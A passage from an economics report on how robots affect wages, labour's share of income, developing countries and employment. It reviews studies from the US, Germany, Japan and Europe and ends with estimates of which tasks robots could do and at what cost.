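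Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than the 33 per cent figure suggests. Robots lose value quickly because newer ones do more for the same money, so the total amount of robot work can keep growing even as old robots become worthless. Labour also need not become worthless when machines are perfect substitutes for it, contrary to Albrecht's claim. In Trammell's example of an economy with perfect substitution, the wage stays constant, and labour's share of income shrinks only because the number of machines grows.

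Even Albrecht's middle case would be a large change, because 60 or 70 per cent of income would go to owners of capital, and capital ownership is very unequal. The two sides also disagree about whether taxing capital would help workers.

### Land, minerals and energy

Owners of scarce factors of production receive part of the robot's $5, and could receive more if robots multiply faster than mines and power stations. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' current share of world income at about 5 per cent and see few signs that it is rising. They note that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of a house's value comes from the building or from being near other people.

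The share could grow a great deal if solar panels and robot factories ever covered much of the land, but Trammell and Patel think that is probably a long way off. The owners may also live abroad. For example, foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources.

### The Turing Trap

Who owns the machines matters less to workers who can bargain for a good wage. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that machines built to imitate people take away this bargaining power. When a machine extends what people can do, as the jet engine did for pilots, people remain indispensable and can demand a share of the value. People whose work a machine replicates depend instead on whoever controls it. They could in principle live well on redistributed income, but they would have little leverage if the owners later decided to stop sharing.

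Part of the argument is about who owns knowledge. A hospital that wants an experienced nurse's skill has to keep paying the nurse, because the skill can't be separated from the person. Once a machine has the skill, a company can own it, copy it and sell it. This closely describes robots that learn from recordings of people at work, because the workers' skill passes to the owner of the model.

Brynjolfsson thinks engineers, managers and governments all favour machines that imitate human abilities too strongly. Engineers like copying a human ability because they know it is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing task than to redesign the business. American tax law favours capital over labour, with a top federal rate in 2021 of 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is less valuable than making new things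 possible, because automating every job in ancient Greece would have made pots and carts free but would not have produced modern medicine.

To test the claim about power, suppose a worker's next-best job pays $14 an hour, and replacing the worker with another person would cost the employer $26 an hour, including hiring and training. The two settle halfway, at $20.

| Machine available to the employer | Worker's fallback | Employer's fallback | Wage |
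|---|---|---|---|
| None | $14 | $26 | $20 |
| Task-specific machine at $16 an hour | $14 | $16 | $15 |
| Versatile robot at $16 that also cuts pay in the next-best job to $10 | $10 | $16 | $13 |

The worker keeps the job in all three cases, but the wage falls simply because a machine is available to do the work. A task-specific machine gives the employer a better alternative to employing the worker. A versatile robot does this too, and it also worsens the worker's alternatives because it can do other jobs too. This supports Brynjolfsson's conclusion for versatile robots.

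The example gives less support to the idea that imitation is the problem. Mechanical switching eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, even though a telephone exchange doesn't resemble an operator. Computer-controlled milling machines don't resemble machinists either. At the family firm that Berger and colleagues visited, they made the firm less dependent on its most skilled workers while its workforce grew. A machine can therefore weaken skilled workers' bargaining position even while it creates jobs.

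Imitation and extension are also hard to separate. The bulldozer in Brynjolfsson's example makes its driver far more valuable than a worker with a shovel, but it also does the work of many people with shovels. He accepts that most technologies do some of both.

The best evidence for the distinction is Autor and colleagues' finding that augmentation patents raised employment in an occupation while automation patents lowered it. This finding doesn't show how either kind of patent affected workers' bargaining power.

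The political part of the argument is harder to test. Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling group with a robot army could suppress a revolution more easily, but they think democracy could survive if people deliberately kept power widely distributed.

### Goods that people value because a person made them

Workers would keep some bargaining power if customers insisted that a person do the work. Trammell considers how far this could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Some goods lose their appeal without a human being. For example, people might still pay to watch human footballers even if robots played better than any of them.

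Even a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. In Trammell's example, a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods only 1. But satisfaction from machine-made goods levels off as they become plentiful, so their price falls. People can't multiply in the same way, so suppose L stays at 1.

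| Machine-made goods, K | Share of spending on human-made goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

When K is 10, another machine-made item adds almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on each other's work. Ordinary growth models tend to leave out such spending because they combine all goods and services into a single kind of output. For example, machines could take over all production of machines while people still wanted human performers.

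Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero in the long run. Many other things will stay scarce too, including natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products. Some spending has no natural limit because it is competitive, as with armies and lawsuits, or because people always want more of the result, such as longer life.

Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Many people already prefer a self-driving taxi to one with a driver, and probably would even if the driver worked for free. If machine-made entertainment becomes extraordinary, spending an evening at an amateur concert will mean giving up something much better.

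The example also assumes that nobody invents new machine-made goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing cars and telephones, could have argued that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Forethought gives the more recent example of Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because competitors kept introducing alternatives. Singers and footballers also start from a small base, since arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6 per cent.

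These comparisons provide some evidence, but we can't tell from them how people will feel about human company when machines can provide everything else. A patient may care much more about having a human nurse than a soda drinker cares about switching brands.

Who earns the income also depends on which goods and services people want from humans. One singer can reach millions of listeners, so a taste for human music could make a few stars rich and leave everyone else with negligible wages. A taste for human care would employ many more people, because a carer can sit with only one patient at a time. Carers would be well paid only if patients had money and there weren't many displaced workers competing for the same jobs.

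### Countries that sell cheap labour

A robot can replace workers in another country without operating there. Suppose making clothes takes the same number of hours everywhere, and an hour of work costs $2 in an exporting country and $20 in the country that buys the clothes. The exporter has an advantage of $18 an hour. If the buying country can use robots at $5 an hour, the advantage shrinks to $3. Shipping, tariffs and delays could easily cost more than that, in which case the exporter's workers would lose the orders even though they are still cheaper than the robots.

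The International Monetary Fund working paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a rich region and a poor one that at first differ only in productivity. Higher productivity raises wages in the rich region, which gives firms there more reason to use robots, so they gain more when robots improve.

Data on industrial robots fit this starting point. Across 43 countries in 2010, those with 10 per cent higher manufacturing wages had about 17 per cent more robots per worker. But middle-income countries' share of the world's robots rose from about 5 per cent in 2010 to almost 24 per cent in 2016, largely because of China. Exporters that automate can keep their customers, though some of their workers' jobs are lost.

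In the model, better robots also attract investment to the rich region. While this lasts, the poor region has less capital and its output falls. A ban on moving capital abroad would prevent the fall, but it would also stop people in the poor region from buying a stake in the rich region's robots. Alonso and colleagues describe owning such a stake as the main way those people could benefit.

The poor region can lose permanently if robots replace mainly unskilled workers. It specialises in goods that need a lot of unskilled work, and robots make those goods cheaper, so it earns less for its exports. This result depends on robots helping skilled workers more than they replace them. Robots able to do skilled manual work would weaken that assumption, though they might harm more workers in both regions.

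For about 75 years the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest, because they could bring in modern equipment and put underused workers to better use. Trammell and Patel predict that if robots can run the equipment anywhere, a large workforce will no longer attract investment, and countries' incomes will depend mostly on the capital they already own. Countries rich in energy would be a partial exception. American firms, for example, are already building data centres in the Gulf.

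Low wages also protect workers for a while, because a robot that does a job for $5 has no market where people do it for $2. In Latin America, about half of workers have informal jobs without legal protection, and informal work might absorb people who lose formal jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models this for imported AI. In the model, informal work becomes more important as a buffer when AI replaces formal workers, but cheaper AI expands formal employment when it makes those workers more productive. A versatile robot would probably be closer to the first case.

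When a country rents robots from abroad, the rental payments leave the country. In the one-hour example, if a sole foreign maker keeps the whole $15, the importing country gets none of the saving and its worker still loses $6. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents, which are programs that carry out office tasks. In its model, wages have already fallen to the lowest level at which people will take paid work, so displaced workers stop working.

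Replacing more people in local services then always reduces the country's income if the suppliers' costs stay the same. The value the country adds in production, measured at constant prices, can still rise if the agent costs little enough. With figures for Brazil, the agent must cost less than about 15 per cent as much as the person it replaces in local services, and less than about 66 per cent as much in industries that can export. The limit is higher for exporters because they can sell more abroad and earn the foreign currency to pay for the agents, whereas an accountant's customers are mostly local.

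If robots worked the same way, a rented robot that replaced a worker paid $20 an hour would have to cost less than $3 an hour in a hotel and about $13 in an export factory. The robot that costs $5 an hour would exceed the hotel's limit even if its maker earned no profit. Local people would presumably maintain physical robots, so more of the money would stay in the country than it does with software. Buyers can also gain from a cheaper service while national income falls.

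Better access to technology may not close the gap between countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, expect AI to add more to growth in advanced economies than in low-income ones, even if low-income countries improve their preparation and access. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, recommend AI that costs less to learn and adopt, rather than access alone. A robot that needed only a few demonstrations to learn a task would fit that advice if it were cheap enough to compete with local wages.

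Reliance on foreign suppliers can also become harder to reverse. In Levy Yeyati's model, a country that stops doing the work itself gradually loses the skills, so going back to human workers becomes more expensive and the supplier can charge more when the contract comes up for renewal.

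## What industrial robots did to jobs and wages

Factories have used industrial robots long enough for economists to check some of the models against data. Most studies rely on counts from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that surveys robot suppliers every year. These counts cover about 90 per cent of the market and show how many robots each industry has in each country, but not which towns or firms have them. Researchers compare regions, countries, firms or individual workers, and the effects they find on jobs and wages depend a good deal on which comparison they use.

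### American local labour markets

The best-known estimates come from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*. They compared 722 American commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. The country added about one robot per thousand workers in that period. Since nobody had counted robots by area, they predicted each area's robot use from its mix of industries:

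predicted robots = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose carmakers add 25 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any. A town with 20 per cent of its jobs in car-making then gets 5 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 2 per cent gets 0.5. If employment falls more in the first town, robots may be the reason.

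But carmakers might have bought robots because they were already in trouble, in which case their towns would have lost jobs anyway. To account for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the number of robots that the same industries added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. Trouble at an American carmaker wouldn't lead Swedish carmakers to buy robots, so if an industry added many robots in both Europe and the United States, the most likely reason is that robots had become better at its work. They also used each area's mix of industries in 1970, before robots could have changed it.

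Each extra robot per thousand workers lowered an area's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with an area that got no robots. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 per thousand inhabitants, so a loss of 3.9 jobs per thousand inhabitants is about six jobs per robot. About a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less money to spend.

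The national effect is smaller than the local one because people elsewhere can buy the cheaper goods and share in the profits. After allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs (3.3 per robot), and wages by 0.42 per cent. These estimates rely on a model in which robots cut costs by 30 per cent and each does the work of three people, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about them than about the local figures. In the same calculation, owners' income from capital rises by 1.87 per cent.

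The local estimates pass several tests. Areas that later got many robots did no worse than others between 1970 and 1990. The industries that bought robots were mostly different from those that lost out to Chinese imports. Investment in computers and other machinery was not associated with lower employment or wages, which fits the task model's prediction that machines harm workers mainly by taking over their tasks.

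The main weakness of the evidence is its heavy dependence on one industry. Carmakers had 38 per cent of the robots, and the local importance of car-making explains 67 per cent of the variation in predicted robot use. Anything else that hurt car towns at the time could distort the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects when they estimated car-making and other industries separately, although the estimates for other industries were less precise. The results also change if the comparison runs to 2014. The loss of employment is then about 40 per cent smaller and the loss of wages about 40 per cent larger, perhaps because falling wages eventually led employers to hire some people back.

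Machinists, assemblers, welders and people who move materials lost the most jobs. For each additional robot per thousand workers, the employment rate fell by 0.57 percentage points among men and 0.34 among women. Men's losses were concentrated in factories, while women lost more jobs outside factories than in them. Wages fell mainly in the bottom third of the wage distribution, but among people without a college degree they fell at almost every wage level. Acemoglu and Restrepo were surprised to find that even people with master's degrees and doctorates did not gain.

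### Germany

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to Germany, where industry had far more robots. It found no effect on total employment across 402 districts between 1994 and 2014, when the average district added about 4.6 robots per thousand workers. Each robot removed about 1.7 factory jobs, but about two jobs appeared in other sectors.

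In Germany, the estimated effect of one more robot per thousand workers on total employment lies between a fall of 0.3 per cent and a rise of 0.4 per cent, by the stricter of two methods for calculating the margin of error. The corresponding local fall in the United States was about 1 per cent, which is outside this range. The separate estimates for factories and services in Germany are less certain. By the stricter method, neither the factory losses nor the service gains are statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 per cent level.

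Most of the new jobs were in services that businesses buy, such as computing, cleaning and security. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained almost none. Dauth and colleagues suggest that automation may have encouraged outsourcing, which would make the shift from manufacturing to services look bigger than it was. If a car plant contracts out a cleaner's job, the statistics show one fewer factory job and one more service job, even though the same person may still be doing the same work.

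People who already worked in German factories became more likely to stay with their employer when robots arrived. About three-quarters of this effect came from people who moved to a different occupation in the same plant, usually one with higher typical pay and less routine work.

Much of the adjustment fell on young people entering the labour market, who would otherwise have taken more than half of the missing factory jobs. They found work in services instead, and in districts with more robots, a larger share of young people had university degrees and a smaller share had completed apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think these young people may have ended up better off, so it would be wrong to count every missing factory job as a loss to someone.

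They also followed individual factory workers for twenty years. Average earnings hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their plant earned more, while those who had to leave lost a significant amount and did not easily recover. Managers and technical scientists gained and machine operators lost. Having a degree made little difference in itself.

Unions may have influenced whether workers stayed at their plant, since a company that can't easily dismiss a welder has a reason to find the welder another job. In districts with above-average union membership, robots raised the number of workers who stayed at their plant by twice as much as in other districts, and factory employment fell by about a third as much. These estimates are imprecise, and strongly unionised districts may differ in other ways.

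### Japan

In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) used data the other studies lacked: the price of robots in Japan for each type of work from 1978 to 2017. Welding robots became much cheaper, and assembly robots less so. Makers of cars and other vehicles use many welding robots, while electronics makers mostly use assembly robots, so the price of automation fell faster for vehicle makers. Adachi and colleagues compared employment across industries whose robot prices had fallen by different amounts.

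When robot prices fell by 1 per cent, an industry used 1.54 per cent more robots and employed 0.44 per cent more people. Its costs fell, and its sales grew enough that it needed more workers despite the added robots. In a comparison of regions, one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2 per cent. Adachi and colleagues report that the same increase reduced employment by 1.6 per cent in the United States.

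Demand could confound this result, because a booming industry might get a discount for buying robots in bulk and would have been hiring anyway. The result held when the prices were those paid by other industries or foreign buyers, and when the industries that bought the most robots were excluded.

It is harder to know how a lower price affects workers. A robot that can do something new may displace them, but a cheaper robot that replaces an old one does not. Adachi and colleagues use falling prices as a sign of both kinds of progress, so their estimate may reflect a good deal of simple replacement. The American method is designed to measure more directly the effect of robots entering new work.

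Japan was also unusual because it adopted robots very early and made them at home, as the same economists point out in a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. A Japanese factory that bought a robot therefore also created work for Japanese robot makers, while an American factory that bought one often created that work abroad.

Other studies link robots to job losses and lower wages. *Robotics technology and firm-level employment adjustment in Japan* uses data on the separate divisions of manufacturing firms, which can show hiring in one division and cuts in another. Firms in industries that installed more robots both created and eliminated more jobs, but they eliminated more than they created. Adachi (2023) found in *Robots and Wage Polarization* that a 10 per cent fall in the cost of robots was associated with a 1.2 per cent fall in wages for American production and transport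 workers.

### Why the countries differ

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. It found that robots raised productivity and wages and had no clear effect on total hours of work, although they reduced less-skilled workers' share of employment. Comparing industries can miss effects outside them, such as shops losing customers when a factory cuts jobs. The results also average over countries where the effects may have been very different.

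| Place and period | Change in total employment for each extra robot per thousand workers | Where the change happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1990–2007 | Local fall of 1 to 1.6 per cent, depending on the calculation | Losses in factories, construction, shops and personal services |
| Germany, 1994–2014 | About zero | Losses in factories, gains in business services |
| Japan, 1978–2017 | Rise of 2.2 per cent | Gains mostly in factories |

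Some of the variation must come from differences in method, particularly for Japan, but exports are also a plausible economic explanation. A company that lowers its prices can sell more, and if it takes the extra sales from foreign competitors, the jobs are lost in another country. In Germany, the gains in services came mainly from robots in the car industry, which exports heavily. Dauth and colleagues suggest that a larger market makes the productivity effect stronger. If so, not every country can repeat the German or Japanese result, because they can't all take sales from one another.

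### Firms that grow while their industry shrinks

Sales also shift in this way between firms within a country. Most firm studies find that companies hire more people after they buy robots, which seems to contradict the American regional results. Suppose an industry has ten identical firms, each with 100 workers and sales of 1,000 units. Two of them buy robots that cut the labour needed per unit by 20 per cent. They lower their prices and each sells 1,400 units, so each needs 112 workers.

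The two firms sell 800 more units between them. If lower prices raise the industry's total sales by only 200 units, the other eight firms together sell 600 fewer.

| | Workers before | Workers after |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms with robots | 200 | 224 |
| Eight firms without robots | 800 | 740 |
| Whole industry | 1,000 | 964 |

Each of the two firms with robots employs 12 per cent more people, but the industry as a whole has lost 36 jobs. It would have avoided a loss only if at least 560 of the 800 extra sales had come from new customers or from competitors abroad.

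The example also shows how a simple comparison of firms can mislead. Employment grew by 12 per cent at the firms with robots and shrank by 7.5 per cent at the others, so robots appear to raise a firm's employment by about 21 per cent relative to its rivals, but much of that gap comes from the rivals' job losses.

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms. Only 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but they were large firms that accounted for about a fifth of manufacturing employment. They grew and hired, while the share of their income that went to workers fell. Their competitors cut jobs, and overall employment in an industry fell by about 3.2 per cent when the share of the industry using robots rose by 20 percentage points.

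Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) reached similar conclusions in *Robots and Firms*, which follows Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Employment grew at firms that adopted robots and fell at firms that didn't. But the adopters were already more productive before they bought robots. A well-run company may both buy robots and win customers, so some of its growth might have happened anyway.

The newest evidence of this kind comes from the Netherlands, where Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, linked import records to the tax records of firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Only 218 of 46,914 firms imported robots, but they employed almost 7 per cent of the workers. Compared with similar firms, they increased output by 14.9 per cent and hours of work by 4.3 per cent, so they needed about 9 per cent less labour for each unit of output. Their labour share fell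 by 4.6 percentage points. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), firms without robots cut hours of work by 6 per cent.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite two studies that cover a wider range of machines than robots and found better outcomes for workers. In one, French manufacturers that invested in modern machinery employed more people, including unskilled production workers. In the other, advanced equipment did not harm low-skilled workers in Finland. These findings don't necessarily conflict with those on robots, because a better lathe may help its operator where a robot would replace them.

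### Workers whose employers automate

Even a growing firm may replace some of its workers. Acemoglu and colleagues used the Dutch tax records to separate workers whose tasks robots can do from everyone else. They found the same pattern under three definitions of the first group: manual workers in routine jobs, people in occupations such as welding and assembly that match known uses of robots, and people with at most secondary schooling.

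In the main estimate, the hourly wages of directly affected workers fell by about 5.4 per cent after their employer adopted robots, while other workers' hourly wages rose by about 3.4 per cent. Directly affected workers also worked fewer hours and were less likely to stay employed.

Part of this gap arose because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential, particularly in jobs that robots don't do. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the loss shrank to about 1 per cent and the gain to about 1.5 per cent. For someone earning €20 an hour, the estimated loss falls from €1.08 to 20 cents an hour. The smaller figure better measures how a robot affects a particular person's hourly pay, but it leaves out people who no longer have a job.

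The measure of robot use is rough. It counts a firm as an adopter once it has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots, far less than a typical industrial robot costs, and it misses robots bought from Dutch suppliers. The data also cover too few years to show long-term effects.

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, a Dutch study by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, covers a broader range of technology, including software, and finds larger losses with a different cause. It examines firms that suddenly spent much more than usual on automation. Over the next five years, people who already worked there lost a total of roughly a tenth of one year's earnings. Their wage rates barely changed, but they lost earnings because more of them left and then spent time without work. Older workers lost the most, and unemployment and other benefits replaced only part of their lost income.

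The Dutch and German studies measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the German finding that young people bore much of the adjustment. The Dutch study follows people who already had jobs at automating firms, so it leaves out young people whom those firms never hired. The German study can count them, and in Germany many older workers kept their jobs by moving within the plant. Older workers are therefore safer where employers keep and retrain their staff, but have more to lose where employers don't.

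### Robots in nursing homes

Nearly all this evidence concerns factories. Care work is a better guide to what versatile robots might do, because much of it is physical and takes place in rooms not designed for machines. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) surveyed Japanese nursing homes over several years about their robots, staff and the tasks people did.

Care homes that adopted robots tended to employ more people and keep them longer. The link was strongest for care workers on part-time or temporary contracts, and for robots that monitor residents, for example by alerting staff when someone gets out of bed at night. Care workers spent more of their time in direct contact with residents, and care improved on measures such as how often staff used physical restraints.

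The homes chose whether to adopt robots, so it is hard to be sure that the robots caused these improvements. A growing, well-managed home might both buy monitoring equipment and hire more staff.

The shortage of care workers in Japan probably matters too. Suppose a home has 40 posts but can fill only 34. If robots make the night shift less exhausting, fewer people resign and the home might fill 37 posts without displacing anyone. A home that could hire as many people as it wanted might use the same robots to employ fewer people at night. These robots also did only a small part of the job. A robot that could wash and dress residents would relieve staff of much more work, but the home could also run with far fewer people.

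### Why automation reaches well-paid jobs first

Workers who lose a factory job often can't find another that pays as well. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2024), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute part of this drop in pay to the loss of a wage premium, which is pay above what the same worker could earn elsewhere. Economists call this premium a rent. It can come from a strong union or from an employer that pays well to discourage people from leaving.

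If one welder earns $30 an hour at a unionised car plant and an equally skilled welder earns $22 at a small workshop, the first welder's wage includes an $8 premium over the next-best job. A robot that does both jobs equally well and costs $25 an hour would save the car plant $5 an hour but cost the workshop an extra $3. The robot would therefore replace the better-paid welder.

The displaced welder loses $8 an hour and the car plant gains $5. If the workshop's wage reflects what a welder produces there, the economy as a whole loses $3 an hour, because it spends $25 on a robot to free a worker who produces $22 an hour elsewhere. Automating is profitable for the plant only because it no longer pays the welder $8 an hour more than the workshop does.

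Acemoglu and Restrepo used American data from 1980 to 2016 to test whether automation eliminated the best-paid jobs within groups of workers. In the groups automation affected most, average pay fell behind that of other groups and pay differences within each group narrowed, as one would expect if the best-paid jobs were disappearing. They estimate that the inefficient loss of wage premiums offset 60 to 90 per cent of automation's productivity gains over the period.

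These figures cover software and other machinery as well as robots. They also depend on distinguishing a wage premium from other reasons for high pay, such as unusual ability or unpleasant conditions, which is difficult. Still, the incentive to automate jobs that pay a premium complicates the German evidence on unions. A union that raises wages gives employers more reason to replace its members, although it may also be able to insist that they get another job in the plant.

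A versatile robot that cost $25 an hour would extend this incentive to well-paid manual jobs outside factories, such as those of dockworkers and hospital porters with good contracts. At $15 an hour, it would be cheaper than both welders. The economy would then gain $7 an hour from replacing the first one, but only if that welder could still get a job paying $22 an hour.

### From industrial robots to versatile ones

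Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the American estimates for industrial robots to a 2015 forecast that the world's stock of robots would quadruple in ten years, adding 5.25 robots per thousand American workers. They calculated that this would lower the employment rate by about 1 percentage point and wage growth by about 2 percentage points over the decade, but warned that the effects might change once robots became widespread. Multiplying the same estimates by the number of general-purpose robots that companies hope to sell may therefore be unreliable.

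The method fails with much larger numbers of robots. If each robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 per cent, about 240 robots per thousand workers would lower them to zero. A country could easily have that many general-purpose robots if they became as common as vans, but the data do not show what would happen to wages at that point, because they come from an economy that added one robot per thousand workers in about fourteen years.

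Counting robots is also a poor way to compare different kinds of machine. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's national calculation, an industrial robot does the work of three people in its tasks. If it takes two humanoids to match one person, as JPMorgan estimates, six humanoids do as much work as one industrial robot. A forecast that treated each humanoid as one industrial robot would then overstate direct displacement sixfold, at least until humanoids got faster.

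The larger difference is in the other jobs available to displaced workers. There were hardly any robots outside manufacturing during these decades, so a German school-leaver who couldn't get a job on a car line could work for a cleaning or security firm. Cleaning and patrolling buildings are among the first jobs that makers of versatile robots would like to automate. If they succeed, the service sector, which made up for Germany's factory job losses, could lose jobs at the same time as the factories.

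Regional comparisons would also become less useful. They work because some places got many more robots than others. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure, Detroit got about nine more per thousand workers than West Palm Beach, which got very few. If homes, shops and hospitals everywhere adopted robots at once, there would be no unaffected region to compare with. Researchers would have to rely more on differences in timing and on what happens to individual workers after their employers buy the machines.

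Some findings about factory robots should still apply to versatile ones. A firm that adopts versatile robots could hire people while its rivals lay off even more, so job growth at the first adopters would be weak evidence that the robots are good for workers. Displaced workers would probably still lose more if they had to leave their employer than if they could move to another job there. But versatile robots might leave even an employer that wanted to keep its staff with fewer jobs to move them to.

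## Which jobs robots could do, and at what cost

Almost all industrial robots worked in factories, so data on them are little help in judging which other jobs newer machines could take over. Two studies from autumn 2026 address that question by breaking American occupations into their parts. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?*, by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, looks at what robots have already been shown to do and estimates the cost of using them. *How exposed is work to robotics?*, by Sebastian Sartor, Robert Seamans and Neil Thompson, measures how far each job depends on abilities that robot developers are still trying to build.

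### What robots can already do

The Anthropic study covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of what people do at work. It rates each physical task by where a robot can do it. From lowest to highest, the ratings are for tasks that no robot can do anywhere, tasks a robot can do in a place built for robots (such as an assembly line), tasks it can do in an orderly human workplace (such as a warehouse), and tasks it can do in an unpredictable place (such as a street). An occupation's score is the average of these ratings, weighted by how much time each task takes.

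Physical tasks take up 46 per cent of American working hours. Robots can do 74 per cent of that work, or 34 per cent of all working hours, in at least one setting. They can do most of it only in limited settings. Welding, for example, counts if a robot can do it well on a production line, even if the same robot would be useless on a building site.

The 34 per cent figure also combines what many different machines can do. Anthropic defines robots as "autonomous physical machines that sense and act", which includes driverless taxis as well as humanoids. If robots can do ten of the tasks in a job, an employer may need a different robot for each. The figure therefore doesn't measure how close anyone is to building one robot that could do all ten.

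In *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese commentary on the study, 中村 (2026) stresses that these numbers are estimates, not measurements from workplaces. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to analyse the jobs and estimate working times, abilities and costs. In some cases it inferred from an example of similar work that robots could do a task. This may make robots look more capable than they are, because a robot that can do one task may fail at a slightly different one, such as folding fitted sheets instead of towels.

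Driving and warehouse jobs score high, which agrees with Epoch AI's review of individual robots. The review found that robots were already used commercially for navigation, including food delivery in several cities, but not for most industrial and household tasks.

By Anthropic's measure, robots' abilities have grown slowly, with robots each year becoming able to do about 2 per cent of the physical work they previously couldn't. If that continued for forty years, they could do about 88 per cent of physical work. That would raise the share of all working hours they could cover from 34 per cent now to 41 per cent. Robots that learn from examples might improve faster, since the historical rate mostly reflects machines that people had to program by hand. But robots can already do far more work than employers have reason to give them, so for now cost limits their use more than ability does.

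### What the work would cost

Anthropic estimated how much employers would have to spend each year for robots to do as much work as one person, including buying and installing the machines, maintenance, electricity and human supervision. By this estimate, robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, measured by working time. That is less than one hour in every hundred of the work robots can do.

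Packing is one of the few jobs in which robots can compete on cost. According to 최, robots can do 97 per cent of the work, so an employer who buys them needs few people for the rest. Automating a welder's whole job, by contrast, costs about five times as much as employing the welder. As 中村 explains, this is because the work around the weld needs extra equipment.

A welder's job is more varied than a packer's, and varied work is expensive to automate with today's machines. The task of welding is not necessarily harder for a robot than packing.

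### How soon robots could become cheaper

Anthropic calculates that robots will take forty years to become cost-competitive for 10 per cent of job tasks if their prices keep falling at the past rate. 최 puts that rate at about 3 per cent a year and reports that a 20 per cent fall in prices would raise the share of tasks to only 0.8 per cent. Forty years of 3 per cent declines implies that prices would have to fall by about 70 per cent (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30) before robots could compete for a tenth of job tasks.

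This makes it possible to recalculate the forecast for faster price falls:

years = ln(0.3) / ln(1 − yearly fall in price)

The table also includes the welder's job, for which robots now cost five times as much as a person and would have to become 80 per cent cheaper to break even.

| Yearly fall in the cost of robot work | Years until robots can compete for 0.8% of work | Years until they can compete for 10% | Years until they match a welder's cost |
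|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7 | 40 | 53 |
| 5% | 4 | 24 | 31 |
| 10% | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 20% | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Some robots have become cheaper much faster than 3 per cent a year. RethinkX cites industry reports that one large humanoid maker's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to about $25,000 in 2025. That is a fall of 71 per cent in two years, which would take about forty years at the forecast rate of 3 per cent a year. RethinkX also cites Goldman Sachs, which reported that the cost of making humanoids fell by about 40 per cent in one year.

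These figures don't mean that robots can now compete for 10 per cent of work. An average price also falls when a company starts selling smaller, simpler models, and a $25,000 humanoid may not be able to do a full day's work. Agility still charges about $200,000 for its Digit humanoid.

The recalculation also assumes that installation, maintenance and supervision get cheaper as quickly as the machine. If the machine accounts for only a quarter of the total cost, as American manufacturers reported for industrial robots, a 71 per cent fall in its price lowers the total by 18 per cent. By Anthropic's estimates, the share of work for which robots can compete would still be below 0.8 per cent. Cheap hardware would bring the date much closer only if robots also became easy to install and needed little supervision.

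Anthropic's calculation also holds wages and the content of jobs fixed. If wages rose by 1 per cent a year while robot prices fell by 3 per cent, robots would reach the 10 per cent mark in about thirty years instead of forty. But if AI software pushed many office workers into physical jobs, as in Kording and Marinescu's model, wages for physical work might fall, and a 20 per cent fall would delay reaching the mark by about seven years.

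Forty years is therefore a useful reference point but a poor prediction. Anthropic itself calculated what would happen if progress sped up. The size of the cost gap is a more robust finding. Robots can already fill 34 per cent of working hours, but even if their price fell by 70 per cent, people would still be cheaper for about 24 of those 34 percentage points.

### One robot for many tasks

The welding example also shows why an estimate based on today's machines could overstate the cost of a versatile robot. Suppose a welder costs $60,000 a year and the job consists of five tasks that take equal time. If each task needs its own machine, at $60,000 a year including installation and maintenance, the five machines cost $300,000 a year and each is idle for four-fifths of the day.

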